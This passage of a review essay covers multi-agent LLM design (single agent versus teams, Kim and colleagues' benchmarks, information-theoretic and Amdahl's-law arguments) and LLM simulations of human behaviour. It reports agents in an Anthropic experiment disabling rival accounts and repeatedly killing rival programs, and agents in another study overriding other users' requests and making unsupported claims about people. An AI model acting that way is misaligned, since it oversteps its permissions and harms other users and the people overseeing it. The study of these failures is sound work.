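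*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the classification to runs on newer models and found that incorrect verification was the fault that best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap follows from the definition, because approving a wrong final answer counts as incorrect verification. Better checking would still prevent some failures, but these percentages don't show how many.

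The classification also reflects the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in those systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When agents have different owners and private information, other problems appear, such as a capable agent that the others never discover. The paper leaves repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversation resets out of its own list because they can occur only in a shared process.

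Agents with separate instructions can work against each other. Anthropic told three agents to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and many disabled rival accounts or wrote scripts that kept stopping rival programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. None of the 14 modes describes sabotage. An orchestrator that knew about all three instructions could have noticed the conflict before any work began.

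### Separate workers or one agent with skills

Separate workers can search in parallel, check a result without having seen the reasoning behind it, and keep material out of the main context when it won't be needed again. Designers can also give each worker only the permissions it needs.

The case for a single agent has grown stronger as designers have found other ways to keep its context small. One way is to use skills, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* defines as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads when it needs them. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* puts a skill's description at about 50 tokens and its full instructions at about 500. An agent with 100 skills can therefore start with about 5,000 tokens of descriptions instead of 50,000 tokens of instructions, then load the full instructions only for the skills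 it needs.

A single agent can also filter out irrelevant material itself, a task that had been one of the main reasons to use workers. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 filter the output of its tools raised its accuracy on BrowseComp from 45.3% to 61.6%.

A single agent might have been better for the heat pump question. The workers' 80,000 tokens would have fitted in one 200,000-token window, so the fact about radiators and the trial results would have been in the same context. The agent could still have missed the connection between them, and it would have taken longer than three workers searching at once.

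Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to merge many of their subagents into the main agent. In comparisons across several business deployments, one agent with skills frequently produced better results than a team of subagents or one agent with a very long prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. Many companies had given each department its own subagent, so the system copied the organisation chart. One company found it hard to keep a consistent tone with customers because it used a dozen specialist subagents.

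Anthropic recommends subagents in three situations: when an overfull context measurably harms a single agent's work, when parallel tasks benefit from fresh contexts, or when one agent struggles with conflicting instructions or too many tools. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports Anthropic's guidance that tool selection gets worse once a prompt contains 30 to 50 tool definitions. Designers who need workers should divide the task by the information each part requires, not by subject. By that rule, workers B and C should have been one worker, because water temperature links their findings.

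The evidence for this advice is suggestive at best. Cornelißen notes that the article doesn't name the customers, including one whose system became about twice as fast, and that it also promotes Anthropic's migration tools. Cases where customers benefited from merging their agents also don't show how often merging fails. In one example, a merged customer support agent became faster but answered a question about a delivery date itself, whereas the old system would have consulted the shipping specialist.

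The guidance is compatible with the 2025 research system, which Anthropic still cites as a good use of subagents. Searches for the board members of different companies are independent, whereas a customer's questions about an invoice and a late parcel may concern the same order. But some old reasons for dividing work no longer apply. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) warns that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do alone, which go out of date as models improve.

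A team can test whether its assumptions still hold by merging its agents one at a time. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic recommends starting with about ten test tasks with known good results, then checking which tasks fail after each change, since the average can stay the same even when individual tasks fail. Each task needs several runs, because in one of Anthropic's examples a new fault appeared in only one of two runs.

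## When several agents do a task better than one

Anthropic's multi-agent research system outperformed a single agent, but it also used more tokens, which may explain much of the gain. To test whether dividing the work itself helps, researchers compare one agent with several using the same model, tools and amount of computation, though computation has proved the hardest of these to control.

### Gains in finance and losses in planning

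Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one of five architectures. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One architecture was a single agent, and the other four were centralised, decentralised, hybrid and independent teams, normally with three workers. Agents on an independent team never communicate, and the program joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.

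| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on websites) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
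| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means that the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, but individual results varied widely.

Individual runs suggest why the results for finance and planning differed so much. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The recipe took one instant lookup and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do.

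In Finance Agent, a single agent researching a merger searched the news, then company filings, and covered neither in much depth. A centralised team assigned regulatory news, filings and the effects on operations to separate agents, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Those three searches don't depend on one another, whereas crafting a wall requires first placing the diorite on the grid.

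Kim and colleagues tried to hold computation constant, but their figures suggest that they didn't. They report matching all systems at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but also that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. A single agent could run its loop at most 10 times per task, while three agents debating for three rounds, with three loops each per round, could run it 27 times in total. Single agents and hybrid teams had almost the same success rates (46.6% and 45.2%), but single agents had 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens and hybrid teams had 13.6.

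Some of the gain on Finance Agent may come from extra computation. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because the teams did worse despite apparently having more computation. But that apparent advantage also weakens Kim and colleagues' explanation for the losses, that messages used up a fixed budget and left too few tokens for reasoning. Pointless division of the work seems a more likely cause.

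### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to their results that predicts a system's success rate. It uses the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate on the task, and several measures of coordination. Two of its terms describe the direct effect of adding agents and how that effect depends on the single agent's success:

effect of adding agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236 × P

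Here P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P = 0.040 ÷ 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. By this rule, adding agents helps on tasks where a single agent's success rate is below about 45% and hurts where it is higher.

A team may help less when one agent already completes most of the tasks, because it has few failures left to fix and many successes it could spoil. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5-nano repaired 5% of the faults alone and 35% in its best team, while Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 70% alone and 55% in its best team.

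The exact figure of 45% is less reliable, because the threshold depends on an estimate of 0.040 that could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155. The results also come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the term estimated at 0.236 rose from 0.004 to 0.105, so that effect could be due to chance.

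They nevertheless call the threshold effect their most robust finding, citing a term that passed the same stricter test. But that term shows only that systems generally do better on tasks that a single agent also does well, not that extra agents stop helping.

Kim and colleagues also checked the threshold on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and it held in 94% of them. Each combination had only 20 tasks per architecture, so part of this agreement could be due to chance. A single agent that scores badly by chance will fall below 45%, and at least one of four teams will then probably beat it.

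The benchmark averages contain exceptions too. A single agent completed 62.9% of the Workbench tasks, yet decentralised teams did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent completed only 34.4%, and three of the four kinds of team did worse. A designer could reasonably treat a high single-agent score as a reason to be cautious about adding agents, but should still check whether the task divides into independent parts.

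### Predicting the ranking without the score

The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning that it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations that Kim and colleagues left out when fitting it. A much simpler equation, using only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little to the predictions.

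Even so, the full equation picked the best architecture for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 54% for an equation based only on the model's ability and 20% for random choice. The equation can choose well despite a low R² because it only has to rank the architectures correctly. Suppose it predicts success rates of 40%, 45% and 50% for three architectures whose true rates are 60%, 65% and 70%. It would still pick the best architecture, even though every prediction is 20 points too low.

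The configurations left out came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. The equation predicted success rates much less accurately on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit it, so someone with a new kind of task can't expect it to be right 87% of the time.

The equation was also inaccurate for newer models. Kim and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three, with a success rate of 56%. The hybrid teams reached only 39% to 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team was best for each model.

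Those best teams beat the single agents, raising the success rate from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The strongest single agent gained the least, which is consistent with the threshold, but three models on one benchmark are weak evidence.

Kim and colleagues also tried mixing strong and weak models, a common way to save money. Among centralised teams, mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. A weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than the reverse in all three model families, with scores of 42% and 37% for Claude models, for example. The strongest model is usually the orchestrator, so this result is worth retesting with current models.

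### Errors with and without a checker

Suppose a task has five subtasks, each of which goes wrong 10% of the time, and the result is correct only if all five are. If the errors are independent and nobody checks the work, the task fails 41% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Now add a checker that catches 70% of the errors and sends the work back for correction. Each subtask then goes wrong only 3% of the time, and the task fails 14% of the time:

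1 − 0.97⁵ = 0.14

A poor checker helps much less. If it catches 30% of the errors, the task still fails 30% of the time. If it rejects correct work, the corrections can introduce new errors, which this calculation doesn't include.

The same arithmetic applies to a single agent that works through five steps. It is a reason to check the work, and using several agents is only one way to do that. For software, a program that runs the tests can be a better checker than another language model.

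Kim and colleagues measured a related quantity, trace-level error amplification. They estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, using the tokens in each run's records. With a single agent set at 1, the figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised teams.

Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, so independent teams gave wrong answers 1.18 times as often, far less than the amplification figure of 17.2 might suggest. Centralised teams failed 53.7% of the time, almost the same rate as single agents. Amplification by itself had no significant effect on success once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other measures in their fitted equation.

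The orchestrator seems to catch some kinds of mistake. Centralised teams left out something they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams and 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, depending on the conditions. But hybrid teams, which have more complicated rules for exchanging messages, had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

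Independent teams were also a weak baseline for judging the orchestrator, because their answers went into the output unchecked. Even a simple majority vote could have removed some mistakes if the agents had made different ones, so the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 probably overstates the value of an orchestrator.

### The data processing inequality

There is a general argument that one agent should do at least as well as several. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start with three quantities. Y is the correct answer, C is the full context available to a single agent, and M stands for the messages that agents in a team pass on. Since the agents write M from C, M can depend on the correct answer only through C:

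Y → C → M

The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

In words, no amount of summarising or rewriting can add information about the answer that wasn't in the original.

Tran and Kiela extend this to mistakes. Let Pₑ(X) be the lowest error rate that any method could achieve if it had only X to go on. Then:

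Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

To prove this, take any method for answering from the messages. Someone with the full context could write the same messages, apply the same method, and get the same error rate. The best method for the full context is therefore at least as good as the best method for the messages.

For example, suppose two witnesses independently answer yes or no with equal probability, and the question is whether their answers agree. Both answers together determine whether they agree, so I(Y; C) is 1 bit and the lowest possible error rate is 0. If a worker passes on only one witness's answer, I(Y; M) is 0 and the next agent can only guess, with an error rate of 50%.

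Anthropic's groups of four agents lost information in a similar way when they failed to pool the facts that only some of them held.

### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela then tested whether real models behave as the argument predicts. They used questions that require several facts in sequence, taken from the FRAMES dataset and the four-step questions in MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

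Each system had a budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. A single agent could use the whole budget. A sequential team had a planner that broke the question into steps, and its workers shared the budget equally. In a parallel-roles team, two agents tried to answer, a third extracted facts, and a fourth looked for pitfalls, so each got a quarter of the budget. The table gives the average accuracy over all models and both sets of questions.

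| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

The teams did better than the single agent with 100 tokens, too few for any system to produce useful reasoning. With 1,000, the single agent was 3 points ahead of debate and nearly 4 ahead of the sequential team. With 10,000, debate and parallel roles nearly matched it. The single agent therefore had little advantage over the best teams at large budgets, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored higher, with 45.8% against 42.8%.

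The budgets were upper limits that the systems didn't always reach. With a budget of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer than 300 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent, about half as many as the sequential team. Google's interface gives only an approximate count of thinking tokens, but the single agent seems to have beaten the team with less computation, which strengthens Tran and Kiela's case. Telling the single agent to consider possible interpretations of the question before answering also raised its score in this test from 33.1% to 35.4%.

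The single agent and the sequential team often failed on different questions. Both answered 265 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly, the single agent alone answered another 124, and the team alone answered another 72. The team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent's. This helped when the single agent had searched too narrowly, but at other times the team drifted away from the question. In 23 cases, the team wrote down the correct answer while reasoning and then gave a different one.

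A system that ran both approaches and always picked the right answer when either found it would have scored 39.2%, compared with 33.1% for the single agent. No judge is that reliable, and running both would use more tokens, but adding a second approach could still improve on the single agent's score.

### When the premise fails

The proof compares a single agent with messages that other agents write from the same context. Workers in a research system usually do something else. They search, read pages and run programs, so their messages also depend on new material W:

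M = g(C, W)

If the answer is in W but not in C, I(Y; M) can be greater than I(Y; C). The inequality doesn't apply here, because M is no longer a function of C alone.

A single agent could run the same searches and add W to its context. The proof would then apply with C and W together in place of C. But the agent would need time to run the searches one after another and enough room in its context for the results. Gathering information this way helps on Finance Agent, whereas the questions in Tran and Kiela's tests required only reasoning over text, without tools. The gains in one study are therefore consistent with the lack of gains in the other.

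The proof also concerns the best possible use of the context, which language models do not achieve. For example, a long number contains all the information about its prime factors, but a message listing them saves a great deal of computation even though it adds no information. Models can also overlook a relevant sentence in a long text.

Tran and Kiela acknowledge this. They write C̃ for the part of the context that a single agent uses effectively, and note that I(Y; C̃) may be less than I(Y; M). To test this, they damaged the text that Qwen3-30B received and gave the model 1,000 thinking tokens.

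With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent was still ahead of the sequential team. At 50% the two were closer, and at 70% the team was clearly better. Replacing tokens with a mask symbol had a similar but weaker effect. Breaking the question into steps apparently helped the model separate the remaining meaning from the noise.

In few real documents are 70% of the words random. In Tran and Kiela's more realistic test, which added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout, though by less than with clean text. Deleting tokens didn't give the team a lasting advantage either. The experiment shows that a single agent's lead can disappear, but not that this happens with ordinary long documents.

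### How much time extra workers save

Several agents can be worth having even if their answers are no better, because they may finish sooner. Amdahl's law, a rule from the study of parallel computers, gives the largest possible speed-up:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and s is the number of workers. If 90% of the work is parallel, ten workers can finish at most 5.3 times as fast as one:

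1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09) = 5.3

If only half of it is parallel, the limit is 1.8:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8

With a hundred workers, the limits would be 9.2 and 2.0. The part that can't be divided soon takes up most of the time.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether teams of agents follow this law. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November. In the preprint, one to five agents worked on three programming projects, such as a library of mathematical functions. Each project had 20 subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on others. All agents on a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

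When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, teams gained the most on highly parallel projects and almost nothing on highly serial ones, as the law predicts. The typical speed-up on highly parallel projects was 2.19, significantly below the limit. Claude teams came close to the limit, and teams using the other two models accounted for most of the shortfall.

In a second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and coordinated by sending messages. The median speed-up over all projects was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. The median was 1.36 when subtasks were assigned in advance. Agents without assignments overwrote each other's files and started writing functions before the parts those functions relied on existed. Their teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assignments.

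These results favour a central plan, but the comparison leaves out the work of making one, because the researchers already knew which subtasks depended on which. An orchestrator would have to work this out and could get it wrong. With fixed assignments, agents also had to wait for slower ones, for a median of 2.64 seconds per round, compared with 1.42 seconds when agents could pick up any remaining subtask.

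Communication overhead grows with team size. Ten agents that all message each other form 45 pairs, while ten workers who report to one coordinator need only ten connections. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' second experiment, larger teams used more tokens without getting faster. Even when the work was assigned in advance, teams on highly serial projects used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

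Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but a team of research agents can use extra agents to cover more sources in the same time. The benefit is then a better answer, which measuring speed would miss.

### Agents as colleagues

Other studies also find that agents have trouble dividing work among themselves. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with well-defined requests and results, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

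Shared coding work is a good test of coordination because the agents have to agree on who changes what. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job. Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, attributes the loss to a lack of social intelligence, not of coding skill. Results from newer models in Anthropic's game-building experiment suggest that coordination may be improving.

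Sometimes the agents belong to different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared a resource such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four such environments. In all four, groups did worse with a separate agent for each user than with one agent for everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some stalled as the teams grew.

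A single shared agent isn't always available, because people may already have their own agents or may not want to share their wishes with a common one. What helped separate agents work together depended on the situation. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again. Ordinary code can enforce this block, so it doesn't rely on the agents' judgement.

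### Organising agents to solve hard mathematics

*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain from organising agents. GPT-6.1 Sol agents worked on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a phased organisation solved 78%.

The phased organisation addresses a problem that Lattimer and colleagues call an "idea basin", in which collaborating agents tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early and stay with it. Their system explores alternatives first and then has a team check each promising answer. The agents therefore exchange ideas only after they have several, which is a sensible precaution when they run on the same model and tend to think alike.

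The percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems. The gap between 8 and 18 is hard to attribute to chance. The gap between 13 and 18 could more plausibly be chance, and a larger set of problems would settle whether it is.

A more serious question is whether the three arrangements used equal computation. The headline results give the share of problems solved but not the number of tokens used. Exploring several approaches and checking every promising answer would normally take more tokens than a single attempt. The results therefore show that the phased organisation solved more problems, but not that it made better use of the same resources.

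Extra attempts alone could make a large difference. Suppose an agent has a 35% chance of solving each problem, and its attempts are independent. Three attempts would then include at least one correct solution 73% of the time:

1 − 0.65³ = 0.73

This figure is too optimistic, because an agent that fails a hard problem once is likely to fail it again, and someone still has to recognise the correct solution. But it is close enough to 78% to make the comparison necessary. Researchers could give the independent agents as many tokens as the phased organisation used and the same team of checkers, then count how many of the 23 problems they solved.

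Lattimer and colleagues also compared organising the same ten agents as one group or as separate teams. On the ProgramLab benchmark, the better structure gained up to 13 percentage points, and which structure was better depended on the task. Keeping the number of agents fixed removes one source of extra computation, but ten agents in one group can still send more messages than ten in separate teams.

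## When a simulation supports a claim about people

Researchers can use a checker to determine whether a team of agents has solved a mathematics problem, but they have no such checker for a simulated electorate or labour market. They instead use four kinds of test to judge whether a simulation is informative about people, and a simulation can pass one while failing the others.

| Test | What researchers compare | Example |
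|---|---|---|
| Believability | The agents' behaviour with readers' ideas of how people behave | People ranking interview answers from Smallville |
| Individual accuracy | Each agent's answers with those of the person it represents | Agents that imitate people who gave long interviews |
| Macro fit | The collective result with real-world data | Simulated and real travel during Hurricane Dorian |
| Robustness | The result with results from versions that differ only in arbitrary ways | The same persona as a paragraph and as a list |

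The first three concern validity, or how well the results support claims about real people. Robustness shows whether the simulation produces a stable result at all.

Believability is the weakest evidence, because language models are very good at writing like a person, which is a different skill from making the choices a person would make. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of Turing's imitation game in which judges compared GPT-4.5 with a real person and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

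### The right result from the wrong mechanism

Macro fit, a simulation's match to population-level data, is weaker evidence than it seems because different mechanisms can produce the same result. Suppose the users of a small social network have 1,000 follows between them, 600 within a party and 400 across party lines. A year later, 75% of follows are within a party. A researcher builds a simulation in which users unfollow people who annoy them. Her agents drop 200 cross-party follows, which leaves 600 of 800, or 75%, within a party. The real users could instead have kept all their follows and added 600 within their own party, which would make 1,200 of 1,600, also 75%.

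On the real network, however, nobody unfollowed anyone. Some users gradually adopted the party of the people they followed, which turned 150 cross-party follows into within-party ones. Within-party follows then made up 750 of the 1,000, which is also 75%.

The mistake matters when somebody acts on the simulation. If the company made it harder to unfollow people, the simulated users would stop sorting themselves by party, but real users would keep doing so. Comparing how many follows each network lost would have exposed the problem, since the simulated network lost a fifth of its follows and the real one lost none. Macro fit is therefore more convincing when it covers several outcomes, especially ones the builders weren't trying to match.

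A simulation's overall result can also be stable while the process behind it varies between runs. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, describe a hypothetical simulation in which realistic-looking communities of like-minded agents form in every run, but they form in different ways, and many agents end up in a different community each time.

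### Agents based on 1,052 interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of how accurately agents simulate individual people. The researchers, several of whom had also worked on Smallville, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. They then made an agent for each person by putting the whole transcript into the prompt and telling the model to imitate that person.

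The people and their agents answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, the participants answered everything again two weeks later. Park and colleagues used this to adjust the agents' scores:

normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy ÷ person's consistency

Here the agent's accuracy is the share of the person's answers that it predicted, and the person's consistency is the share that he or she repeated two weeks later. The averages were 68.85% and 81.25%:

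0.6885 ÷ 0.8125 = 0.85

A score of 1 means that the agent predicts a person's answers as well as the person repeats them, but an agent can score higher. Suppose someone answers each question at random, with a 90% chance of "yes" and a 10% chance of "no". Two rounds of answers would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but an agent that always answered "yes" would be right 90% of the time and score 1.10.

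The score should also be compared with simpler baselines. Random guessing would score 0.33, and agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview added 0.14. Much of that gain didn't require the full two hours, since agents still scored 0.79 after the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript.

Interviews didn't help the agents predict people's choices in economic games with real payouts. Park and colleagues revised the study in 2026 and reran it on Claude Opus 5.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, every version of the agents had an average error of 0.27 to 0.29, about the same as predicting the average choice for everybody (0.28). People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible.

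The 1,052 agents never met each other, so the study tests a sample, not a system.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments measure how people's responses change with their circumstances, which is closer to what most simulations are for. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) draws on 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. GPT-4 answered as simulated participants in each condition, and the difference in its answers between conditions was the predicted effect.

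The predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on much the same archive, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. Correlations stayed high for studies that were unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain those correlations.

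However, the predicted effects were too large. Bickley, an economist who wrote about the *Nature* paper, puts them at around twice the real size. This matters even if a researcher uses the simulation only to plan an experiment. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who expects twice the real effect will recruit a quarter of the people she needs.

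The 1,052 agents exaggerated effects more. Park and colleagues had them take part in five experiments that the human participants had also done. In the original version of the paper, the simulated and real effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98, but one real effect was more than ten times as large as any of the others, so nearly any predictions that got it roughly right would have produced a high correlation. The revision has no such outlier, and the correlation is still 0.92. But even the best-informed agents overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. An experiment whose sample size was based on an estimate that far off would have about a twenty-fourth of the participants it needed.

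Simulated participants also reproduce the average effect of a single factor (a main effect) better than they reproduce interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. An interaction occurs, for example, if an appeal to duty persuades older people but annoys younger ones. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. According to *The AI interviewer*, the model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Explanations of social behaviour often involve interactions, so the lower figure is more relevant to researchers who want to know why something happens.

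### The case for using simulations now

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, drew on an earlier round of these results to defend simulated participants. They name five problems, all of which they consider tractable:

- **Diversity.** Simulated people are too alike. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Language models almost always picked 19 or 20, whereas people's choices varied widely and had a median of 17.
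- **Bias.** The model is systematically wrong about particular groups.
- **Sycophancy.** The model tries to please the user, which can make simulated people too agreeable or too trusting.
- **Alienness.** The model gets a human-looking result by a process unlike a human's. On personality tests, for instance, models reproduced broad patterns but not the answers to individual questions.
- **Generalisation.** Researchers have mostly tested simulations on well-studied populations and standard questions, and accuracy there may not carry over to new ones.

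Their main argument for optimism is that most studies had used only a small fraction of the methods that could make simulations more accurate. They suggest giving the model much more information about each person, training it on data from social science, and asking it to predict behaviour as an expert would instead of playing a character. In the meantime, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false one.

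The revised study by Park and colleagues tests two of these suggestions. They measured eight ways in which agents with only demographic information differed from people. Adding interviews and survey answers closed a median of 53.5% of the gap. The spread of the agents' answers, for example, rose from 70% to 87% of the spread among people. Training a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' own answers closed a median of 69%. Neither method made choices in the economic games less unrealistically rational. (Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, though they had designed the study and collected the data before that.)

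Anthis and colleagues seem to be right that better information helps with diversity. Alienness and generalisation look like harder problems. Researchers can find such errors by comparing a simulation with human data, but a simulation would be most useful where they have no such data.

### Digital twins

In this literature, a digital twin is an agent that imitates one person based on their answers to many survey questions. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 covers more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions. Twins built from it predicted withheld answers with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. That is slightly better than the agents made from interviews.

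In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Brucks and colleagues gave the same twins a harder test. The 23 researchers, from various parts of social science, each wanted to know whether twins worked in their own area. They preregistered their plans and compared each twin with the person it represented. The results varied across areas and individuals, but the twins "largely failed to faithfully mimic human responses".

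The twins could score 88% on accuracy and still fail badly because an agent can score well by giving the most common answer. If 70% of people answer "yes" to a question, an agent that always answers "yes" is right about 70% of them without using any information about them as individuals.

Park and colleagues repeated one of the checks from the digital-twin study to see whether their agents had this fault. Agents with only demographic information agreed 61% of the time with the people they represented and 75% of the time with a generic agent that had no information about the person. Agents with interviews and survey answers agreed 73% of the time with the person and 64% of the time with the generic agent.

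More information helped in that case, but the twins already had hundreds of answers to draw on. The kind of question may matter more than the amount of information. A held-back survey question often resembles others the person has answered, whereas a new experiment may require a kind of decision that appears nowhere in the prompt.

### From convincing individuals to a convincing society

The agent that always answers "yes" performs even worse when copies of it simulate a population. It correctly predicts the answers of about 70% of individuals, but a poll of 1,000 such agents would show complete agreement on a question that divides people 70 to 30. If the agents then discussed the question, none of them would encounter an opposing view.

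Taillandier and colleagues call this kind of problem the micro-to-macro validity gap. Faults in individual agents, such as inconsistency or a pull towards an average persona, can grow, shrink or combine as the agents interact, and may produce an artificial consensus. The gap is easy to miss because people who read sensible conversations tend to trust the society that results from them, a mistake called the "fluency fallacy". Starting with varied personas doesn't rule out the problem, since the agents may still come to behave alike. Taillandier and colleagues rightly say this should be measured in each simulation.

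They also warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous environment makes inadequately tested agents seem credible. EconAgent's match with Okun's law is a good example because it came from the simulation's equations. Taillandier and colleagues would require a simulation with language models to explain more than a version with a few simple rules does.

Larooij and Törnberg make a related argument in their review, *Validation is the Central Challenge for Generative Social Simulation* (2026). Critics had long complained that agent-based models were unrealistic, hard to check against data and sensitive to their builders' assumptions. According to Ye and colleagues' summary of the review, language models may make agents more realistic, but they also bring new sources of uncertainty. Nobody can fully inspect the models, they have cultural biases, and their answers vary from run to run and with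 the wording of the prompt. A more realistic simulation can therefore be harder to validate than a less realistic one.

### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues measured how much the wording matters. Their first experiment, published in May 2026, used a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for ten rounds. In each round, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing.

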